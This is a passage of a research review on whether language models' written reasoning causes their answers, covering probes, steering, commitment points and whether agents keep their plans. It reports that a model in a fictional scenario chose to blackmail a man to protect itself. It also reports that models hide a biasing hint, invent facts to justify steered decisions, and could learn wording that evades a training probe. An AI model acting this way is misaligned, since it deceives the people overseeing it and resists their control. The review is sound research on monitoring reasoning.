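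The researchers applied both tests to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences containing calculations had the most effect on the answer when the model was forced to answer immediately. When the model was allowed to continue reasoning, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the most effect on its final answer.

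In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted five digits of four bits each, or 20 bits. In its thirteenth sentence, it started converting the number to decimal instead. That sentence sharply raised the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after it didn't show this improvement, because the model still had to work out that the number is 419,430 in decimal and then count its binary digits. It later noticed the conflict with its first answer and explained that leading zeros don't count.

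Bogdan and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. They didn't fully account for cases where the model would have reached the same idea by another route. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Thought Branches* by removing a sentence repeatedly until its content stopped reappearing. They studied a fictional scenario in which a model can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Planning sentences were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect on that choice.

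Macar and colleagues also found that editing in sentences of doubt or ethical concern did little to reduce blackmail when the researchers wrote the sentences by hand or took them from other contexts. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that point in the reasoning reduced blackmail much more, in some cases to zero. An experiment that pastes in unfamiliar text and finds no change may therefore underestimate how much the model relies on its own reasoning.

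### Telling guidance from justification

When changing a plan changes the answer, the plan may have guided useful work. It may also have determined the answer immediately, with the rest of the text only justifying it. Resampling the plan can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the answer will change with the plan.

To test whether the text after a plan is reasoning or justification, a researcher can keep the plan fixed and make the model answer right after it, then again after each later step. If the model already gives its final answer right after the plan, the later text is justification. If it reaches that answer only after further steps, the plan had not settled the answer. The researcher can also replace the steps with unrelated text of the same length to check whether their content matters, since Brauer and colleagues found that some models can keep computing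 while they process filler.

On this test, the base-16 solution is a case of guidance. The plan to convert to decimal made the right answer likely before the model could give it. Bogdan and colleagues' wider results also suggest that plans determined which calculations the model did, and that calculations changed the answer it could give. But this evidence comes from one main model and a few problems that it solved only some of the time. On easy problems, the model may settle on an answer much sooner.

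Reasoning can also be biased towards an answer and still help to produce it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 responses that gave this answer without mentioning the hint, then copied increasingly long portions of the reasoning into prompts that left the hint out. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. The hint had biased the reasoning, which then influenced the model's answer even when the hint was gone.

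Detecting this kind of bias also requires changing the commitment. A researcher can plant a bad plan and see whether the model's reasoning leads it to abandon the plan. Gemma usually abandoned a planted wrong answer about even numbers, but it lost nothing by doing so. A model trained with a match reward might keep a planted plan even when its own reasoning shows that the plan is bad.

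## Measurements inside the model of decisions made before the reasoning

Editing a model's text can show whether the text affects the outcome, but not whether the model had decided before it wrote anything. If it had, an announcement at the top of the response only reports that decision, and the reasoning below might be post-hoc with or without the announcement. To look for these early decisions, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. None of the studies below rewarded models for keeping to a stated plan, so they show how early models settle on an outcome without that incentive.

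### How probes and steering work

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers. To test for an early decision, a researcher records one of these lists at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning. The model then reasons and answers, and the researcher labels the recorded list with the outcome, such as "called a tool" or "called no tool". After collecting many examples, the researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the outcome from the numbers, and tests it on prompts that weren't used in training.

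Probes are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that led to a tool call than to a randomly chosen prompt that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is more informative than accuracy when one outcome is rare. If a model calls a tool 13% of the time, a probe that always predicts "no tool" is right 87% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

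A high AUC doesn't prove that the model has decided. If a prompt offers no tools, a probe can predict that the model won't call one just by detecting the empty list, even if the model makes its decision much later. Steering tests for cause by changing the activations:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀),

where h is the original activation, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations on prompts that did and didn't lead to a tool call, and α sets the strength. If this changes the model's choice more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, the direction influences the choice.

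### What probes find before the first reasoning token

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, probed two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks that test whether a model should call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model changed its decision or the early probe was wrong.

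Cox and colleagues found a similar result for yes-or-no questions in five models that had no special training in reasoning. The table shows their figures averaged over the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Judging sports statements | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
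| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The answer was easiest to predict on tasks where reasoning didn't help. On logical deduction, the models seem to have worked out much of the answer as they wrote. But within that task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and its answers were also the most predictable beforehand, with an AUC of 0.878.

### What happens when researchers push the decision

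Esakkiraja and colleagues steered each model towards and away from calling a tool, and report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. These are the rates at the strongest setting, with 100 new prompts per figure:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call to no call | No call to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
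| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, flipped no decisions. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

When steering changed the model's decision, the reasoning often justified the new one. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it notes the same mismatch, then argues that it should set the volume to 100. Two AI judges compared the steered and unsteered responses. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of those, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

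Steering the model away from tool calls had a different effect. For the same model and benchmark, the judges agreed on 27 such flips, 18 of which showed long hesitation. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model hesitated over whether the city name also needed a state, and eventually asked the user for more details instead of searching.

Cox and colleagues compared steering with random pushes of equal size. Strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if the model were reduced to guessing between yes and no. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers. Some of the resulting arguments were coherent but began from a false premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In others, the premises were true but didn't support the answer. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called that same statement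 implausible.

Cases like the limes suggest that steering can change the answer without acting through the written argument. But Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so the steering may have favoured one answer only when the model came to write it. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept steering while the model reasoned. The justifications the model invented might therefore have helped to produce the tool call, much as a hidden hint gradually biased the reasoning in Macar and colleagues' experiment. Stopping the steering at the first reasoning token would test whether an early decision survives the reasoning.

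The results for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, were an exception. Cox and colleagues could predict its answers with an AUC above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on its chain of thought. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues successfully steered two other reasoning models. They left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because it sends each token through only some of its parts, which they thought required a different technique. Steering may have failed on GPT-OSS 20B because of the method used, not because of how the model decides.

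### When the answer settles during the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of finding out, partway through the reasoning, which option a model will choose on a multiple-choice question:

- A probe predicts the choice from the activations so far.
- Forced answering makes the model choose immediately, as in Lanham and colleagues' truncation test.
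- A monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the answer the model has settled on, or replies that the text doesn't show one.

If the first two methods identify the answer long before the monitor does, the model has an answer that its text hasn't revealed. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports that a probe on a single token was at most 32% accurate, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. A probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far averaged 88% accuracy over the whole reasoning.

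On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of mostly recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised this pattern as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier set and 0.012 on the harder one. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. Difficulty also depends on the model, since smaller models had less of the answer available at the start of the same easy questions.

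Even on easy questions, some of the reasoning was useful. On a question about printing in Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Such rethinking was less than half as common in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. But moments of doubt didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy.

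*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Groningen, reports a search for the sentence at which a model's answer settles. The researchers cut the reasoning after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence the most. If confidence after successive sentences runs 0.10, 0.15, 0.85, 0.90, the boundary is the third sentence. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled suddenly.

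The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS 20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends more on the model family than on the task. They left out problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the models needed some of their reasoning text to solve the rest. Before the boundary, a model was often fairly confident in one or more wrong answers that it later dropped. After the boundary, its confidence stayed high, though many sentences still expressed doubt or rechecked the work.

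Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to AIME problems. With a fifth of the numbers altered, the model kept its answer 61% of the time if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model kept the whole first part intact when the changes came after the boundary, but lost the later text, where it might have caught an error, when they came before. When half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, so the model did not ignore that text completely. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling it useless, since it might help with follow-up questions or calibrating confidence.

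In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when the correct answer becomes probable inside a model with when it appears in the written reasoning, for nine models on seven benchmarks. They measured the answer's probability at each step with a logit lens, which converts activations inside the model into probabilities for the next word. A step counts as aligned if this probability is above 0.3 and the answer has appeared in the text, or if neither is true. If the probability passes 0.3 at step 3 of a ten-step solution and the text gives the answer at step 8, steps 3 to 7 are misaligned and the score is 50%. Scores averaged 61.9% and ranged from 4% to 92% across combinations of model and benchmark.

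Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. Of all the labels their detectors applied, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", where the text continues but the internal probability hardly changes. The term refers to the timing and doesn't imply that the text is false. Replacing the text of steps that had only this label left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the models didn't need its content.

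The alignment score is harder to interpret because it also counts a mismatch when the text mentions the right answer only as one possibility. Li and colleagues found lower alignment where reasoning improved accuracy the most, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues' finding that text and activations change together on hard questions. But the correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one benchmark, ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles.

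### When the probe detects the next word

When a model has to write the names of the candidates it is weighing, its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to produce it, and a probe may wrongly classify that information as a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using synthetic puzzles in which a model considers several named candidates before choosing one.

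They took the activations from the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet named the right one. They then trained two probes of the same design on them, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result, with 86.7% for the next name and 24.0% for the final answer.

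The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. It was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B named the answer in its conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then wrote the second candidate's name in 70% of cases, but its final answer to the puzzle almost never changed.

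The probe might have been too weak to detect a decision that was there. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations, and the probe detected the signal even at a tenth of full strength. A real decision could still take a form that this probe can't detect.

Their follow-up gave the opposite result. On MMLU questions, they used a probe like Boppana and colleagues', which combines activations from all the text so far. For Qwen3-8B, it beat the best constant guess by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option mentioned. It could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted that wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so the probe wasn't just detecting the correct answer.

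The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and choice of tokens. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some of the probes failed to train, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Their steering test also failed its validity check, and they drew no conclusion from it.

The objection is strongest against a logit lens, because it reads the words a model is close to writing. It is weaker against forced answering, because the model has to give an answer, and against probes at the end of the prompt, because the next words there are the opening of the reasoning rather than a candidate answer. Those probes need a different check of whether the prompt's text alone would predict the outcome equally well.

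### A decision that formed during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026) included that check in *Why2Speak*. In their study, Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of these points, for example when the group has accepted a wrong fact. The model can run with or without reasoning, so they could compare the two.

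Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier given only the text of the conversation reached 0.631, and the difference is within the margin of error. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model formed its decision while reasoning.

The late figure is weak evidence by itself, because by then the probe may be detecting a decision the model has already written down. The low early figure is more informative, because the method can find an early decision when one exists. When Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997.

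The model's behaviour supports the same conclusion. The untrained model chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent without reasoning, and at 23.2% with it. To separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having any text there, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning short or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. The filler changed more decisions than the cut did. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back towards those the model made with the full reasoning. The content had a modest but reliable effect, smaller than a simple cutting test would suggest.

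This also explains why a reward for relying on the reasoning didn't work. Mendi and Bent gave correct decisions a 30% bonus if they differed from the decision the model made when its reasoning was cut short. Training with this bonus didn't make the model rely more on the content of its reasoning. As with the CIR reward in Yu and colleagues' experiments, a model can earn the bonus just by deciding badly when interrupted.

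Probes on Qwen3-4B predicted its tool calls with an AUC above 0.9 before it reasoned. The difference in task probably matters more than the difference in size. A prompt often makes it obvious whether a tool is needed, whereas Qwen3-8B was almost useless at deciding when to speak until it reasoned. This explanation fits the contrast between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*, and the weaker results of Cox and colleagues' probes on logical deduction. However, Mendi and Bent ran their full set of probes on only one model and one set of synthetic conversations.

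### Training a model to stop after it has decided

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a probe to discourage text written after the decision. Their method, ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning), works as follows:

1. A base model solves training problems, and the researchers force an answer after each step. Every step after the first correct forced answer gets the label "post-commitment".
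2. They train a probe to detect these steps from the base model's activations, then freeze both the probe and a copy of the base model.
3. During GRPO training, the model writes its attempts, and the frozen copy processes the same text. If the probe's average score for an attempt reaches a threshold, the attempt's reward and its advantage are both set to zero.

Suppose two of four attempts are correct and the probe flags one of them. The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The unflagged correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the two wrong ones get about −0.58. The flagged attempt gets an advantage of zero, so training neither reinforces it nor directly discourages it.

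Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with ordinary GRPO. In the table, "flagged" is the share of solutions that the probe classified as containing post-commitment text. For ToolUse, it is instead the average share of planning passages.

| Test | Flagged, GRPO | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.6% | 0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
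| ToolUse (tool calls) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The paper reports reductions of 11% to 100% in flagged solutions, but the 100% figure, on GSM8K, is a fall from three in 500 to none. Only the programming result is large, and ProFIL's effect on accuracy there is unclear. Its best score during training was higher than GRPO's, 37% against 30%, but its final model solved slightly fewer test problems.

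On the same programming problems, an ordinary length penalty produced the shortest reasoning but raised the flagged share to 37.4%. A length penalty rewards any cut, so a model can shorten the useful part of its reasoning and keep the repetition. If a model padded its reasoning to hit an announced token budget, ProFIL would also counteract the reward for hitting it, because the probe learns to flag padding after the answer.

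Training against a probe risks teaching the model to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Freezing the copy removes one way to do this, because the model can then change the activations that the probe reads only by changing its text. But it could still learn wording that the probe fails to flag.

Parekh and Goyal checked for this by labelling new programming solutions with forced answers, and the original probe still separated the two kinds perfectly. A GPT-4.1 judge that didn't see the probe's scores rated 73% of ProFIL's programming solutions as faithful, compared with 49% for GRPO. (The conference abstract of *Drop the Act* reports the same 24-point gain but lists the judge as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.) When another judge compared pairs of programming solutions, it found GRPO's more padded only 57% of the time, not far from chance.

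The frozen copy also limits the probe to detecting when the base model would have had the answer, given the text so far. If training leads the new model to settle on answers earlier, perhaps before it writes anything, the probe won't detect the change, and reasoning that has become post-hoc can pass the filter. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalizing high probe confidence before the reasoning begins, which would target early decisions directly. But if the probe read the activations of the model in training, the model could earn the reward by changing how it represents an early decision while still deciding just as early.

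## Observations of agents carrying out plans

Many of the models in the experiments so far answered a single question in a single response. An agent acts many times and usually learns something from each action, for example that a file is missing or that a test fails in a new way. Its later reasoning can therefore draw on information it lacked when it announced its plan. None of the studies below trained agents to keep to a plan, so they show how closely agents follow one without a match reward.

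### How often agents keep the plans they write

Oota and colleagues tested three open models on household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Each model wrote a plan, then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in its context. Oota and colleagues use the term "plan declaration–execution gap" for the mismatch between the plan and the agent's actions.

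For each run, a program removed any text in the plan that didn't describe an action, then tried to match every remaining step to an action with the same purpose and target. A run passed only if all of these steps appeared in the planned order. The program ignored extra actions in between and didn't check whether the actions succeeded. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
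|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents kept longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps, and 6% of those with more than ten. Some of this decline comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. An agent that has an 85% chance of carrying out each step will keep 61% of its three-step plans and 20% of its ten-step plans. But on ALFWorld, Gemma kept 50% of its plans with four or five steps and 5% of those with six or seven, where a constant rate per step would predict about 36%. The longer plans on ALFWorld often divided subgoals into smaller steps, and agents rarely kept hierarchical plans of this kind.

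A strict check of whether an agent kept to its plan counts both sensible shortcuts and real mistakes as failures. Suppose an agent plans to look for a tomato in the fridge, then look on the countertop, and then heat the tomato. If it finds the tomato in the fridge, skips the countertop and goes straight to the microwave, it fails the check. It also fails if it searches both places but forgets to heat the tomato.

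People find these judgements hard too. Two annotators who reviewed 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them. Their kappa was only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, partly because it is often unclear what counts as keeping a plan.

Oota and colleagues didn't edit the agents' reasoning, so their results don't show whether it influenced these departures.

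### What software enforcement changes

Oota and colleagues also ran every task with each of their four programs that impose a way of planning. The table gives DeepSeek-V4's success rates.

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in context, not enforced | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Enforced: fixed plan | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Enforced: plan revised after each step if needed | 63.3% | 39.5% |
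| Enforced: subgoals given to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Enforced: several plans tried, best run chosen | 91.8% | 40.0% |

The best program for each benchmark raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. These programs change much more than whether the agent keeps its plan, so the whole rise can't be credited to better adherence. The ALFWorld program has the model write roughly three plans, carries out each from a fresh start, and uses a judge model to pick the best run. The SWE-bench program splits the task into subgoals and coordinates the workers' results. Both usually generate more text than an ordinary agent.

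Extra attempts explain only part of the gain on ALFWorld. When DeepSeek-V4 made three attempts without a plan and the same judge chose among them, it succeeded 53% of the time. A perfect judge would have raised that to only 60%.

The fixed-plan program comes closest to testing enforcement alone. Compared with having the plan only in context, it raised Gemma's success on ALFWorld from 15% to 52% but lowered DeepSeek-V4's success on WebArena from 47% to 37%. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate enforcement, because the models could choose other kinds of plan in the unenforced runs.

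Enforcing the order of a plan doesn't ensure that the agent finishes it. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's subgoal plans averaged about 14 steps, of which it completed about two before the run ended. Even so, this approach solved more bugs than any other.

When DeepSeek-V4 chose its own way of planning, it succeeded 72% of the time on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench. Oota and colleagues then shuffled each model's choices across tasks and found no reliable difference in expected success between the shuffled and real choices. An observer who sees such a choice learns which ways of planning the model tends to prefer, but little about what the task needs.

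### Plans that the developer supplies

*From Plan to Action* examines 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets language models fix software bugs. The developers, rather than the agents, wrote the plan. Their instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch. The study therefore measures how closely agents follow instructions, and an agent may treat its own plan differently. Its own plan is more likely to suit its habits, but a model trained to follow instructions may be less likely to keep to a plan it wrote itself.

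The researchers score compliance by measuring the share of planned phases that appear, the share that appear in the right order, and how far the agent avoids phases outside the plan. They then take the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits has completed two of four phases, in order and without additions. It scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives an overall compliance of 0.63.

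Devstral-small, a coding model, nearly always followed the planned order but added steps such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. The two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, left out phases more often. All four models are small or fairly old by now, and current ones may follow instructions more closely.

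When researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the planned phases in order, presumably because it had learned this routine in training. So when an agent's actions match its plan, the plan may have had little effect on them.

A plan can also help an agent that doesn't follow it. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and DeepSeek-R1's success fell sharply even though it had followed the plan less closely than the others.

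Repeating the plan every five steps improved success in all four models. Compliance clearly rose in DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same in the other three. The researchers suggest that reminders keep an agent from getting sidetracked, for example by exploring unrelated directories, as its context fills with files and error messages.

The study also found that models did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. The poor plans were versions of the standard plan that left out either the reproduction test or the final check. GPT-5 mini, for instance, did much worse when the plan left out the final check, which it normally used to catch and repair bad patches. An incomplete plan may discourage a model from taking a step it would have taken without a plan.

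The DeepSeek-R1 results are weaker evidence for this. When the plan left out the reproduction test, the model failed to format its tool calls correctly on 349 of 497 bugs. But it did the same on 413 bugs when the researchers added a summary of the changes at the end. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the model's sensitivity to changes in its instructions rather than from the quality of the plan.

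The researchers also changed the order of the plan, telling the agents to patch the code before writing the reproduction test. Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. Someone who saw only the compliance score would count this against the agent, although reproducing a bug before fixing it is ordinary good practice.

### Decisions carried out at once

Agents keep to their announcements much more reliably when they act on them immediately. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker against each other. For each move, the agent first wrote its decision on a labelled line, such as "DECISION: call", then gave the move in a format the game program could read. The move contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

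This is a much easier test than keeping to a plan. The agent receives no new information between the decision and the move, so it has no reason to change the decision and only needs to repeat a word it has just written.

Wang also tried a cruder method, in which a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and treated the last one as the decision. This made the agents look far less consistent, with apparent contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. The method fails because agents discuss moves they don't intend to make. If an agent writes "I should raise, though against a cautious player it might be best to call" and then raises, the program wrongly records a contradiction. The program also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's responses.

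A match reward that extracts decisions from free text could make the same mistake. It would then penalise consistent attempts and teach the model to avoid mentioning alternatives, even though mentioning them is useful to anyone reading the reasoning.

Wang found a larger problem earlier in the process, between the reasoning and the decision. In a separate test, the agent had to write down its equity (its estimated chance of winning), the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule, but decided to call when the rule required a raise.

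Haiku misapplied the rule this way in 11.3% of its decisions, counting only cases where its estimate of the equity was reasonable and the choice wasn't close. DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%. In a further run, Haiku's rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% when it was told to apply the rule mechanically and leave out remarks about the quality of its hand.

In 99.5% of these cases, Haiku was more cautious than the rule. Wang argues that errors in comparing the numbers would go in both directions, so caution must be overriding the rule. That is plausible, but raising is the boldest move available, so when the rule requires a raise, any departure from it has to be more cautious. If the rule usually required a raise in these hands, nearly all of the errors would be cautious whatever caused them.

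The rule also came from the prompt, and it is crude. In the example that Wang prints, Haiku explained that its hand was only of "marginal strength against multiple opponents", which a good player might consider a reason not to raise. Haiku broke the rule it had stated, but its decision may not have been a mistake. The explanation appears after the decision line, so it can't have influenced the decision.

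If a developer rewarded these agents for making the move they had named, nearly every attempt would already earn the reward. The reward would do nothing to make the decision follow from the reasoning.

### How coding products use plans

Several coding products let the user approve a plan before the agent changes any files. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes plan mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In this mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the code and writes a plan. The software normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can also ask for changes or edit the plan directly.

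When the user approves the plan, plan mode ends and the agent starts editing. It either asks before each edit or works in auto mode, depending on what the user chose. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, involve unfamiliar systems or appear to follow hostile instructions in something the agent has read. An agent can pass these safety and permission checks while departing from the plan. If it tries to edit a file that the plan didn't mention, a user who reviews each edit can object, but in auto mode the edit will probably go ahead if it serves the request.

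xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that drafts a plan for approval before editing, and that can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous. xAI recommends the mode for unclear requirements and major restructuring, but not for obvious bug fixes or pure research. Plan mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also lets the agent ask the user questions before it starts work.

For longer jobs, OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* provides a template for a detailed plan. OpenAI worded it to make the model "implement precisely what a plan specifies". But it is only an instruction, and experiments with SWE-agent suggest that models will follow it to varying degrees.

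OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends removing any instruction for the model to tell the user its plan before starting, because such an instruction may cause the model to stop before it has finished the work. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to cut detailed step-by-step guidance and let the model choose its own path unless the product requires a particular one.

The guide for GPT-5.3-Codex includes a planning tool and rules for using it. The model should skip the tool for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks and update its plan after completing a step. Before finishing, it should mark every item as done, blocked or cancelled, and give a reason for anything blocked or cancelled. A user can then see which steps the agent dropped and why, but the agent writes these entries itself, so the user can confirm them only by checking the action log.

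Under the heading "promise discipline", the guide also tells the model not to commit to tests or broad restructuring unless it will do them now. This should prevent some broken promises, but partly by making plans smaller.

### When an agent should depart from its plan

The clearest reason to abandon a plan is that the user wants something else. OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept new instructions, such as a correction or a changed requirement, while they are working. An agent that finished its original plan after such a message would fail the user even though it kept to the plan.

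An agent may also discover that a step doesn't work. Working without a plan, each model in *From Plan to Action* fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. Chance explains many of these, but 4 to 16 per model remained when the researchers counted only bugs with consistent results across repeated runs. When following the plan, the models had written faulty tests to reproduce the bugs and then kept changing their patches to pass them. They wrote correct patches when they had no plan and skipped the test. An agent that recognised the faulty test would have been right to drop that step. However, the researchers warn that a model may also have remembered the correct patch from its training data.

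To depart from its plan for good reasons, an agent has to notice that something has gone wrong, and many agents rarely check. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave AI models 50 tasks in which a hidden formal model determines whether each action is possible. The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan in advance. When agents acted step by step and an impossible action ended the run, none solved more than 40%.

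Acting step by step shouldn't have been harder, because an agent could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out. But the agents changed things far more often than they inspected them. When a task was impossible, they recognised this in fewer than 10% of runs. The study included older models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current agents may do better.

Letting an agent revise its plan doesn't always help, either. Oota and colleagues wrote one program that holds the agent to a fixed plan and another that lets it revise the remaining steps as it goes. Agents did better with revision in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and worse in five. All three models did better with revision on ALFWorld, where an agent often doesn't know in advance where an object is. On SWE-bench, the share of bugs fixed was lower with revision than with a fixed plan for both Qwen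 (24% versus 30%) and Gemma (17% versus 25%). These models may have revised plans that they should have kept. But the two programs also call the model in different ways, so the comparison is rough and the difference may not be due to revision alone.

None of these studies scores justified departures separately. Oota and colleagues come closest. Besides the strict program, they used a judge model that compares an agent's actions with its current plan, and they told it not to penalise valid revisions that the agent had made explicitly. This excuses some departures, but it doesn't count them, test whether the new plan was better, or credit an agent that sensibly changes course without announcing it. *From Plan to Action* treats every departure as lower compliance and recommends using compliance as a signal during training and monitoring, but not as something to maximise.

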